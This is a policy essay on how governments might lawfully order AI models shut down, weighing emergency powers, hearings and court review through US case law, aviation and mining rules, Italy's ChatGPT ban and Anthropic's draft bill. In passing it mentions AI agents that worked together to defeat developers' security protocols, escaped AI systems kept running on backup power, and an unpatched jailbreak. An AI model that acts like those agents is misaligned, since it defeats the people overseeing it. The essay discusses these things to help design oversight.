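Most of these people are asking for a clear power, not necessarily an unconditional one. Jacobs's announcement also includes a promise of due process, and Lieu wants "clear authority and process". The campaigners quoted in support of Lieu's bill don't mention published reasons, expiry dates or court review. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but support for making developers build an off switch is little evidence of how freely voters want officials to use it. Unqualified support for fast orders with few conditions therefore comes mostly from officials, and it rests on four arguments.

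### Harm may spread faster than a hearing

An AI system can do serious, irreversible damage within hours, while even a quick hearing takes days. A government that has to hold a hearing first will sometimes act too late, so officials should be able to act before the hearing.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, supports the first premise, saying frontier systems will soon be able to run offensive cyber operations "at machine speed". Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols.

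Industrial safety offers a precedent for shutting systems down without a hearing first. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. But a refinery's sensors compare a measurement such as pressure with a limit that engineers agreed beforehand, whereas in June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was a serious hazard.

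Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) give this argument some support in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Supporters of executive orders will see this as a gap in the law that Congress should close. However, Colgan and colleagues also found obstacles that new legal powers would not remove. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

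These obstacles are smaller for a hosted model, because the developer can refuse requests. The argument from speed is then fairly strong, but it only justifies holding the hearing after the order. It doesn't justify skipping the hearing or leaving out an end date, which an official can add to a letter in a minute.

### The evidence may be secret or useful to attackers

Supporters of fast orders argue that officials should be able to issue them privately and without giving reasons, because officials sometimes can't reveal their evidence safely. Publishing evidence from a spy or an intercepted message would expose the source, and publishing a working jailbreak would teach attackers how to use it.

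The June order may have involved both problems. The jailbreak still worked when Lutnick sent his letter, and it kept working until Anthropic switched the models off. According to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If that was true, an announcement would have alerted the group that it had been detected.

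But secrecy can keep information from the only party able to fix the problem. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House "didn't raise Chinese access to Mythos" when the two sides discussed the jailbreak. A company can't close an account it doesn't know is suspicious. Officials who fear a public leak could still brief a few cleared employees.

A more practical defence of private letters is that, as Just Security points out, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to one-off private directives unless the government is willing to consider wider safety rules for AI. This explains why Lutnick used a letter, but it is a weak argument for relying on letters in future, since the government could write the rules. The secrecy argument justifies withholding facts better than it justifies withholding the legal basis for an order, because an attacker learns very little from being told that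 an order rests on section 744.22.

### Judges lack technical knowledge

Deciding whether a jailbreak is dangerous requires testing the model, comparing it with other models, and estimating what a hostile government could do with the results. Agencies can hire people who do this and combine their findings with intelligence reports. Most judges trained as lawyers and see only what the parties bring them. A judge is therefore more likely than an agency to get the answer wrong, and should leave the decision to the agency.

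The Kill Switch Act partly follows this reasoning. It would leave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps defend computer networks, to define which models and incidents the power covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*.

One weakness of this argument is that it assumes the decision-maker is also the expert. Lutnick signed the June letter, but by Anthropic's account the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in question. If that is right, deferring to Lutnick would have meant overriding the experts. A judge who knows nothing about jailbreaks can still ask whether the agency tested the model and whether the order matches the results. Judges in patent and medical cases rely on expert witnesses for technical evidence, though they usually have far more time.

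Other disputes about these orders are not technical. Whether using a model counts as exporting it is a question about the meaning of a law, on which a commerce secretary has no obvious advantage over a judge. Technical skill also settles only some of the questions about kill switches. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

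### Waiting may cost more than a mistake

Wrongly delaying an order is much worse than wrongly shutting down a harmless model, so officials should act even when the danger is unlikely. During a delay, people may die or attackers may cripple a power grid, whereas after a mistaken shutdown people lose money and convenience until the developer switches the model back on. Supporters can point to how quickly Lutnick eased the June order. Two weeks after sending it, he let selected institutions use Mythos 5 again because he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

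As an example with invented numbers, suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a hosted model is dangerous. They can shut it down now or first hold a two-day hearing, which we assume always reaches the right answer. Mistakenly shutting down a harmless model for two weeks costs $400 million. There is a 90% chance that the model is harmless, so the expected cost of acting now is $360 million. The expected cost of waiting is 10% of the harm a dangerous model would do during the two days.

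| Harm in two days if the model is dangerous (invented) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $360 million | Act now |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $360 million | Wait |

The two choices cost the same when the harm is $3.6 billion. If the harm is $20 billion, officials should act now even on a 2% chance of danger. If it is $1 billion, they should wait unless the chance of danger is about 29% or more.

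So the result depends mainly on how much harm happens *during the wait*. The total damage that the model could ever do doesn't matter in this example, because officials end up shutting down a dangerous model either way. People who make this argument often compare a catastrophe with a few weeks of lost business, which is the right comparison only if the catastrophe would happen before the hearing ended. (A real hearing could also wrongly clear a dangerous model, and then the later damage would count too. That would favour acting now.)

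The cost of a mistaken order also depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose the loss from a shutdown builds up evenly, and the hearing takes place in the two days after the order instead of before it. A mistake then costs about $57 million instead of $400 million, and the expected cost of acting first falls to about $51 million, which is cheaper than waiting even in the second row of the table. The cost argument therefore supports fast orders but is a poor argument for orders with few conditions, because quick correction keeps the cost of a mistake low.

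Two of the inputs are also less certain than they look. A mistaken order may damage security, because defenders lose the model too. The cybersecurity executives who wrote to Lutnick in June argued that his restrictions could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). And the officials who estimate the danger have a reason to overestimate it, because they would take the blame for an attack but bear almost none of the harm from a needless shutdown.

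### What the Supreme Court has allowed

American courts have often given the executive considerable discretion on national security. Three Supreme Court decisions are especially useful to supporters of fast orders.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the Iran hostage crisis. An engineering company said Iran owed it more than $3 million, and a court had frozen Iranian assets to secure the claim. To free the hostages, President Carter agreed to release such assets and move the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA allowed the president to cancel the freeze and transfer the assets. It found no statute that specifically allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted presidents settling claims with foreign governments. A supporter of fast orders can argue from this that officials don't always need a statute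 that exactly describes what they did, although the justices said they were deciding on narrow grounds.

In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the State Department's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was travelling abroad to expose the agency's officers and sources. The Passport Act did not mention revocation on such grounds, but the Court held that the Act allowed it and that the department could act before giving Agee a hearing. The Court added that matters of foreign policy and national security are "rarely proper subjects for judicial intervention".

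*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a law against giving "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations. An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that even this could help terrorism, for example by giving the PKK legitimacy. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban on that training despite the group's free speech claim. It said "the lack of competence on the part of the courts is marked" when it comes to gathering evidence and drawing inferences about national security. It also said the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before judges gave weight to its conclusions.

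These decisions support the arguments from speed and expertise, but they give less support to orders with few conditions. In *Agee*, the Court approved the revocation partly because Agee had received "a statement of reasons and an opportunity for a prompt postrevocation hearing". The State Department had offered to hold it within five days of a request. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, apparently gave Anthropic no facts. In *Holder*, Congress had itself found that any contribution to these groups helps their terrorism, and the Court refused to defer to the government on what the First Amendment means. Judges heard and decided the challenge in all three cases, so the cases show that courts may review such decisions lightly, not that officials can escape review.

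### The steel seizure and the need for a statute

The main legal objection comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with a national steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger American soldiers. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. It held that no statute allowed the seizure and that the emergency did not give the president a power Congress had withheld.

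Justice Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947. It had instead given him a slower procedure, which let a court delay a strike for up to 80 days, and he chose not to use it. Jackson suspected that the framers left out a general emergency power because they thought such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

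Supporters of the June order reply that Lutnick, unlike Truman, had a statute. Summarising the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) writes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is "exactly the kind of dual-use capability the regime exists to govern". Dual-use means having both civilian and military uses. Having a statute weakens a challenge based on *Youngstown*, but only for actions the statute authorises. The government apparently skipped ECRA's slower procedure for emerging technologies, and a challenger could compare that with Truman's choice in 1952. Lieu's office, which favours shutdown powers, says the department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

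The better reply is that Congress can pass a law that plainly authorises emergency shutdowns. Officials acting under it would be in Jackson's strongest category, and *Youngstown* would pose little obstacle. Days before the June letter, as Rozenshtein reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a blocking power, though he wanted it tied to outside assessment and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

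A new statute would settle whether officials may act, but they would still be bound by the constitutional guarantee of due process. That is why the Court in *Agee* asked about reasons and a hearing even after finding that Congress had authorised the revocation. Congress would also have to decide which conditions to attach to a new shutdown power, and it could add an expiry date or a publication rule in the same bill.

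## The case for acting first and justifying the order within days

Under the middle position, officials may switch a model off at once without a hearing, but within days they would have to publish the order's legal basis and their reasons, and persuade someone outside their chain of command that the emergency is real. The order would lapse on a fixed date unless they renewed it. Renewal needs limits too. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the US securities regulator from stringing together ten-day trading suspensions on the same facts.

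For more than a century, American courts have let the government act first and hold the hearing later, in cases about poultry, disability payments, a racehorse and coal mines.

### When officials may act before a hearing

In October 1906 a cold-storage warehouse in Chicago took in 47 barrels of poultry from a wholesale dealer. City health officials decided that the meat had gone bad and demanded it for destruction, which a local ordinance let them do without notice or a hearing, as PastPaperHero's *N. Am. Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chi* recounts. The company refused because it believed the poultry was fit to eat and would keep for three months, according to Quimbee's *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago*. If so, the city could have held a hearing while the poultry stayed in storage. The U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless held in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908)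 that the city did not have to hold a hearing before it seized the food. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would be liable if the poultry had been wholesome. Destroying food is more drastic than shutting down an AI model, because a developer can switch the model back on.

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Court let the government stop a man's disability payments before giving him a full hearing. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, judges weigh three factors:

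1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong decision, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguards.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows that officials can be allowed to act first but required to justify the action promptly. A New York racing steward suspended John Barchi, a harness-horse trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test following a race in June 1976. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. New York law entitled him to a hearing after the suspension began but set no date for it, and it gave the racing board up to 30 more days to decide. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing because its testing official's word was enough for probable cause.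 But the suspension was unconstitutional because Barchi might well have served all of it before he could make the state prove its case. The state had "little or no" interest in delay once the suspension had begun, so the hearing had to start and finish "without appreciable delay".

The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, three days longer than Barchi's suspension. Barchi also had 16 days to give investigators his side between the race board's notice and the start of his suspension. Anthropic had a few hours at most, if its account is right, and no practical way to get a hearing afterwards.

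The coal case is the most useful of the four for designing a law. A mine-waste dam collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972 and killed 124 people. Congress later required the interior secretary to halt mining at once wherever an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened serious environmental harm. A mine operator could ask the secretary for temporary relief, and the secretary had to answer within five days. If the secretary refused, the operator could go to court. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.

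A trial judge blocked these immediate orders, partly because inspectors had issued three against one company, which suffered significant losses before officials overturned them on appeal. The judge also wanted requests for relief answered within 24 hours. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on both points in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). It accepted the five days allowed for answering requests and treated the overturned orders as evidence that the review procedure worked.

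They also relied on how precisely Congress had defined the danger. Inspectors had to ask, for example, whether a rational person would stay exposed to it until it was fixed. The export rule that Lutnick cited requires only an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, which gives a developer much less guidance about what would get its model shut down.

### The three factors applied to a model

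No judge seems to have weighed a model shutdown in this way. The government might argue that no weighing is needed, because due process protects only an existing right and nobody has a right to export. Unlike Barchi, who held a state licence, Anthropic had no licence to lose. The company could reply that the order also ended its service to American customers, who had paid for it.

If a court reached the three factors, the private interest would be large. Anthropic lost its two best models, and customers such as Legion lost the basis of their own products. The government could say that it took nothing away, since the company kept its computers and its weights. In *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), a federal court in Tennessee similarly distinguished ordering a mine operator to stop from physically taking property. But a developer can't later recover two weeks of lost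 sales, whereas a disability claimant who won a later hearing got full back pay, as the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains.

The risk of error depends on the evidence. The dispute in June was about what the jailbreak could do, and Anthropic's later comparison with other models shows that part of this could have been tested easily. Extra procedure, even just a written reply from the company and a few days of tests, would therefore have been valuable. It would add less if investigators had caught a model breaking into a hospital's network, because the parties would have little to dispute.

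The government's interest in skipping a hearing is very strong while a dangerous hosted model is running, and it drops sharply when the model goes off. From then on, a hearing costs officials some time and perhaps some trouble over secret evidence, but it no longer gives attackers extra days. (The case for skipping the hearing is weaker from the start for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.)

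Together, the factors would probably allow the government to shut down a hosted model before a hearing, as long as it offers one soon afterwards. The government would still need evidence when it acts. In Barchi's case the state had an expert's finding. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a signed assessment from the government's own testers.

### How aviation emergency orders work

US aviation law already contains most of this design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and it can suspend or revoke a certificate when safety requires. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, which normally puts the FAA's order on hold until the NTSB decides. In an emergency, the FAA can make the order effective immediately, and the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44709* sets out the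 procedure that follows.

The statute requires the FAA to tell a certificate holder its reasons before it acts, with no exception for emergencies. In an emergency, the holder loses the chance to answer first. The order must also state that an emergency exists, under the definition in federal regulations (eCFR).

The holder then has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review that claim. An NTSB judge must rule within five days of the request. According to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, the judge considers whether freezing the order during the appeal would probably compromise safety, and must allow relevant evidence from both sides, such as sworn statements. If the judge finds no emergency, the holder gets the certificate back for the time being, though the FAA may still win the appeal. The ruling is quick partly because it is final. Under the Code of Federal Regulations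 (2010), nobody could appeal it to the full board.

The certificate holder can separately appeal the order itself within ten days, and the hearing must be over within 30, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The board must issue a final decision within 60 days of the filing, and the FAA's findings of fact do not bind it. The losing side then has another 60 days to go to a federal court, according to the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012).

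If the same deadlines had applied to the letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, and everyone had used all the time allowed, the dates would have been these:

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Company disputes the emergency | 48 hours after receipt | 14 June |
| Judge rules on the emergency | 5 days after the request | 19 June |
| Company appeals against the order | 10 days after service | 22 June |
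| Board decides the appeal | 60 days after the appeal | 21 August |
| Loser goes to court | 60 days after the decision | 20 October |

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, eleven days after the ruling on the emergency would have come and more than seven weeks before the final decision would have. For a short shutdown, then, the five-day ruling provides nearly all of the protection. Congress added that step only in 2000. Before then, if the FAA said there was an emergency, its order stayed in force until the board decided the whole appeal.

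The Kill Switch Act has the same first two deadlines as the aviation process, but the developer would send its objection to the secretary who had issued the order. This omits the more important half of the aviation design, review by someone other than the issuing official. A secretary who has just decided that a model is dangerous is unlikely to reverse that decision a week later.

In aviation law, Section 44709 sets no consequence if the board misses its 60-day deadline, whereas a mining order lapses automatically if officials fail to hold the hearing. An AI statute could combine the aviation deadline with the automatic lapse. It could also borrow from railway law (*49 USC 20104*), which requires an emergency order to describe the dangerous condition and explain how to get relief. Judging by the published passages, Lutnick's letter appears not to have described the dangerous condition as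 that law would require.

The harder problem is finding a reviewer. The NTSB's judges hear aviation cases regularly and apply safety standards that the industry knows. AI has no comparable body, and developers and governments don't agree on how dangerous a jailbreak must be before it counts as an emergency. A new panel would need security clearances, technical staff and access to the model, and Congress would have to create it before an emergency. Five days may also be too short for a developer to test a complicated claim. Pilots can waive the fast timetable when they want more time to prepare, and AI companies would need the same choice.

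### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came fairly close to this model in 2023. On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order. He signed alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for the authority's four-member board.

The Garante's published order, *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), is short, but it cites Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and gives reasons. Stanzione found that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected and had no proper legal basis for training on those data. ChatGPT also produced inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check whether its users were old enough. The company had 20 days to respond and could appeal to an ordinary court.

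The order also had a time limit. A measure the president issues alone loses all effect, back to the day of signing, unless the board ratifies it at its first available meeting, within 30 days at most. The board ratified this one on 8 April. That check was weaker than it sounds, because Stanzione sits on the board himself and the order had no end date once ratified.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. Its managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later the board adopted nine measures in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the order as soon as OpenAI had carried out seven of them, which were due by 30 April. The seven included a public notice explaining how the company trained on personal data, a tool for objecting to that use, and a page asking users their age. A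 plan for stricter age checks and a publicity campaign could follow. ChatGPT was back on 28 April after OpenAI made the changes, DW reported.

So within two weeks OpenAI had a public list of what would end the shutdown, which Anthropic never got. It is less clear that there was an emergency. ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months, and a missing privacy notice does not do more damage by the hour, as a cyberattack might. The best argument for urgency was probably that children were using ChatGPT without an age check. A judge who had to decide whether waiting would compromise safety, as in aviation, might have suspended the order.

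No court has settled whether OpenAI broke the law. The authority fined the company €15 million in November 2024, and the Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. OpenAI had by then set up in Ireland, so the case belonged to the Irish regulator. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the 2023 ban changed the product within weeks, which no fine achieved. That is a success for the authority, but it also shows a weakness in acting first, because a company that can get its service back by accepting conditions has little reason to ask a judge whether the accusations were true.

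The January 2025 order against DeepSeek had fewer limits. The full board adopted it, so the ratification rule and its 30-day limit did not apply. The board made the ban "definitive" even though it had opened its investigation only that day. It had some reason to be firm, because Garante privacy found that people in Italy could still use DeepSeek's website after the company removed its app from Italian app stores.

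The ban was still in force more than a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. A renewal date would have made the authority report periodically on what its investigation had found, though it probably would not have brought DeepSeek back, since the company had fixed nothing. The European Union puts a time limit on its own crisis measures for large online platforms.

### What Anthropic proposed two days before the order

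On 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which calls for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. The proposal would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those three risks worse.

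The developer would have to publish its own risk assessments and hire an independent evaluator to check them. A government agency could then act if the documents were missing, the evaluator was not independent or qualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

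Anthropic suggests several limits on this power and leaves lawmakers to combine them. The agency might have to sue for every remedy. If a catastrophe is imminent, it could be allowed to impose provisional remedies that officials would have to reverse "after a set period if a court does not uphold them". It could be allowed to act only on the four grounds, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge remedies in a fast court procedure. Anthropic also wants "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards on the agency's power to change which developers the rules cover.

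The provisional remedy follows the middle position and includes both an expiry date and court review. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the remedy should last, and presents it as an exception to suing first. A draft bill Anthropic circulated in October relies even more heavily on courts. None of the listed safeguards would directly require the agency to publish its reasons, although a lawsuit would normally reveal most of those reasons.

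The rule barring the agency from relying on its own judgment is poorly suited to emergencies. If it had applied in June, the government could not have acted on Amazon's report unless Anthropic's assessment or its evaluator had found a catastrophic risk. Risk reports would come out only every six months, but people can find a jailbreak three days after a model's release. An emergency power probably has to let officials rely on their own testers, with the reviewer checking them afterwards.

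Anthropic has an interest here because it is one of the few companies a government could use the power against. Narrow grounds and early access to a judge would protect its sales. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted a different accusation, that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That accusation is less convincing because the thresholds would exempt small competitors. However, a rival just above the thresholds would find the testing and outside evaluations harder to afford than Anthropic would. The publication date at least shows that Anthropic wasn't inventing safeguards in response to its own shutdown.

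### Losses that a later ruling can't repair

The main objection to acting first is that a company may win its hearing but never recover the customers it lost in the meantime. One justice, in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barry v. Barchi*, cited the trial court's finding that even a temporary suspension can irreparably damage a horse trainer's livelihood. Legion said much the same about its software business in June. A developer that is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was, may be especially exposed to such harm.

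Supporters of the middle position should admit that a hearing can't undo the damage, but it can stop the damage from growing. A successful challenge under the aviation timetable would have ended the Fable 5 shutdown after about a week instead of eighteen days. A public finding that there was no emergency would also help repair trust. Lutnick's withdrawal didn't, because it left customers to guess whether the danger had been real, whether Anthropic had fixed it, or whether the two sides had made a deal.

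Congress could address some of the remaining harm by promising compensation when a reviewer finds that a shutdown was unjustified, much as Chicago's officials were liable if they destroyed good poultry. Anthropic does not include compensation among its safeguards. The losses would be hard to measure, particularly the business lost from customers who never signed up because of the order. Officials might also hesitate when they should act, though less so if the Treasury paid instead of their own department.

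None of this helps much against an official who wants to hurt a company and doesn't mind losing the hearing. A one-week order timed for a product launch or a share sale could do most of its harm before any reviewer ruled. Requiring a tester's signed finding before the shutdown would make such an order harder to issue, but a determined official might still find someone to sign. People who think such abuse is likely have good reason to want a judge involved before the order takes effect.

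## The case for asking a judge first

The strictest position has two versions. Under a court-first rule, the government can halt a model only after a judge agrees. Under the other version, the government has no general power to halt models. Officials could still enforce ordinary law, for example by prosecuting a developer for a crime, but a judge couldn't approve a shutdown just because a model was dangerous, since no law would authorize one.

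### Opposition to any general power

Few people, if any, in the dispute over Fable 5 openly hold the second version. Two American think tanks that seem likely to hold it, the libertarian Cato Institute and the free-market R Street Institute, attacked the June order, but neither endorsed that version.

The Cato Institute judged the order by four principles of the rule of law: people should know the rules that apply to them and be able to adjust to them in advance, and officials should act only with clear authority and treat like cases alike. Cato objected that the public learned of the order from Anthropic, that nobody expected it, that its legal basis was doubtful, and that other companies with similar models should have received letters too. It wants Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. A fast order under a clear and public statute could satisfy all four principles, so Cato's argument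 supports the middle position about as well as the strict one.

The R Street Institute asked whether the government now has a "kill-switch for American AI labs every time a vulnerability surfaces". The worry is fair because all software has flaws, and an official looking for a pretext will usually find one. R Street also argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit. That explains why a rule about nationality was unworkable, since an American can forward the model's answers to anyone. But a shutdown was workable because Anthropic's own computers were a chokepoint, which the company closed in an evening. R Street wants durable, predictable frameworks, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) calls for light-touch regulation that addresses "core concerns". Either could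 include a narrow emergency power.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 comes closer to the second version. It permits state restrictions on the lawful private use of computing resources only if they are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. But an order issued in a real emergency would presumably meet that test, and the law doesn't bind the federal government.

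Under the second version, the government depends on the developer's cooperation. Developers will usually cooperate when their model is plainly hurting people, if only because they fear lawsuits. The hard case is when the developer thinks the danger is minor and officials disagree, which Sacks says happened in June.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It puts ideas from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's June framework, into legislative language, and it is a court-first design. To block a model's release or use, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists what the department would have to show:

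- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

A Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. In ordinary use, a harm is imminent when it is about to happen. But a model that can help with a devastating cyberattack might be on sale for months before anyone uses it that way. A judge could find that risk grave and still refuse the petition because nobody could say when the attack would come. On the public evidence, the department would probably have lost in June, because Lutnick apparently identified no planned attack in his letter and Anthropic's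 tests suggested that the flaws in Amazon's report were minor.

Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, notes that no publicly disclosed AI accident has reached the draft's threshold. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the test concerns the risk of future harm, so an incident that hurt nobody could still meet it, and because a power meant for catastrophes should be used rarely.

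*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the closest account of the draft's wording. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check developers' models. This is the opposite of *Holder*, in which the Supreme Court gave weight to the government's conclusions about national security. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be unlikely to ignore them, but the one-sided instruction could change the outcome of a close case. Adding a clause that tells the court to consider both harms would fix this.

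The evaluators are a bigger problem. They would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the developer they were checking. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". In a court-first system, a judge can act only on the evidence that the department brings, so if the evaluators miss a danger, the department may have nothing to put in its petition.

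Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to LawAI, the Act grew out of a discussion draft, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to support that draft. Hashim thinks Anthropic's bill is weaker on evaluators and on blocking models, but better on companies' security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks the bill could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

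### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply. Cimino wrote that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, and that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He accepted that too strict a test would leave the government unable to use the power in a real emergency. He said the thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look, and he promised to rewrite the language on state laws.

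Cimino also wrote that the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both can be true only if requiring an export licence doesn't count as suspending a model, though in June it had that effect. If the bill leaves export controls in place, Lutnick's successor could ignore the new court procedure and send another letter. If it doesn't, the government could suspend a model only by meeting a high standard in court, and the critics' complaints about that standard would become much more serious.

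Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is sympathetic to strict safety rules, replied that officials should take a model down first and argue about it later, under a formal mechanism that the company could quickly challenge in court. He rejected Cimino's comparison with workplace safety because ordinary industrial accidents can't end in a permanent loss of human control.

The workplace law is still a useful model. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds workers in imminent danger can't close the site. The labour secretary has to ask a federal court, which can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the employer. An order issued this way lasts at most five days. Somebody outside the department reads the evidence before anything stops, and an official with no evidence would have to admit that in writing. These checks make the judge's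 role more than a formality, though Mowshowitz calls this the take-it-down-first plan "with a fig leaf". Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc describes a similar temporary order in Anthropic's draft, and adding one would answer much of the criticism.

### Prior restraint and the film censors

Lawyers have another reason to want a judge involved early, because American courts presume that *prior restraints* are unconstitutional. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971, the Nixon administration had to ask the courts for an injunction to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and it lost in the Supreme Court.

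The main case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have passed it, but convicted him anyway. If the censors rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court to get it released. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six.

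The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set out the safeguards that a censorship scheme needs. The censor must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect the film. Any restraint before the court rules may last only for a short, fixed period and may do no more than preserve the status quo. The court must reach its final decision promptly.

The June order had none of these safeguards. But *Freedman* lets officials hold a film back briefly on their own authority. It therefore supports a rule that officials who act first must themselves go to court within days, but not quite a rule that they must go to court before acting.

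The status quo condition is a further difficulty because switching off a model that millions of people may already be using changes a great deal. Holding back a film changes little, since a film waiting for a licence has no audience yet. *Freedman* therefore fits a short hold before release much better than it fits an order like the one in June.

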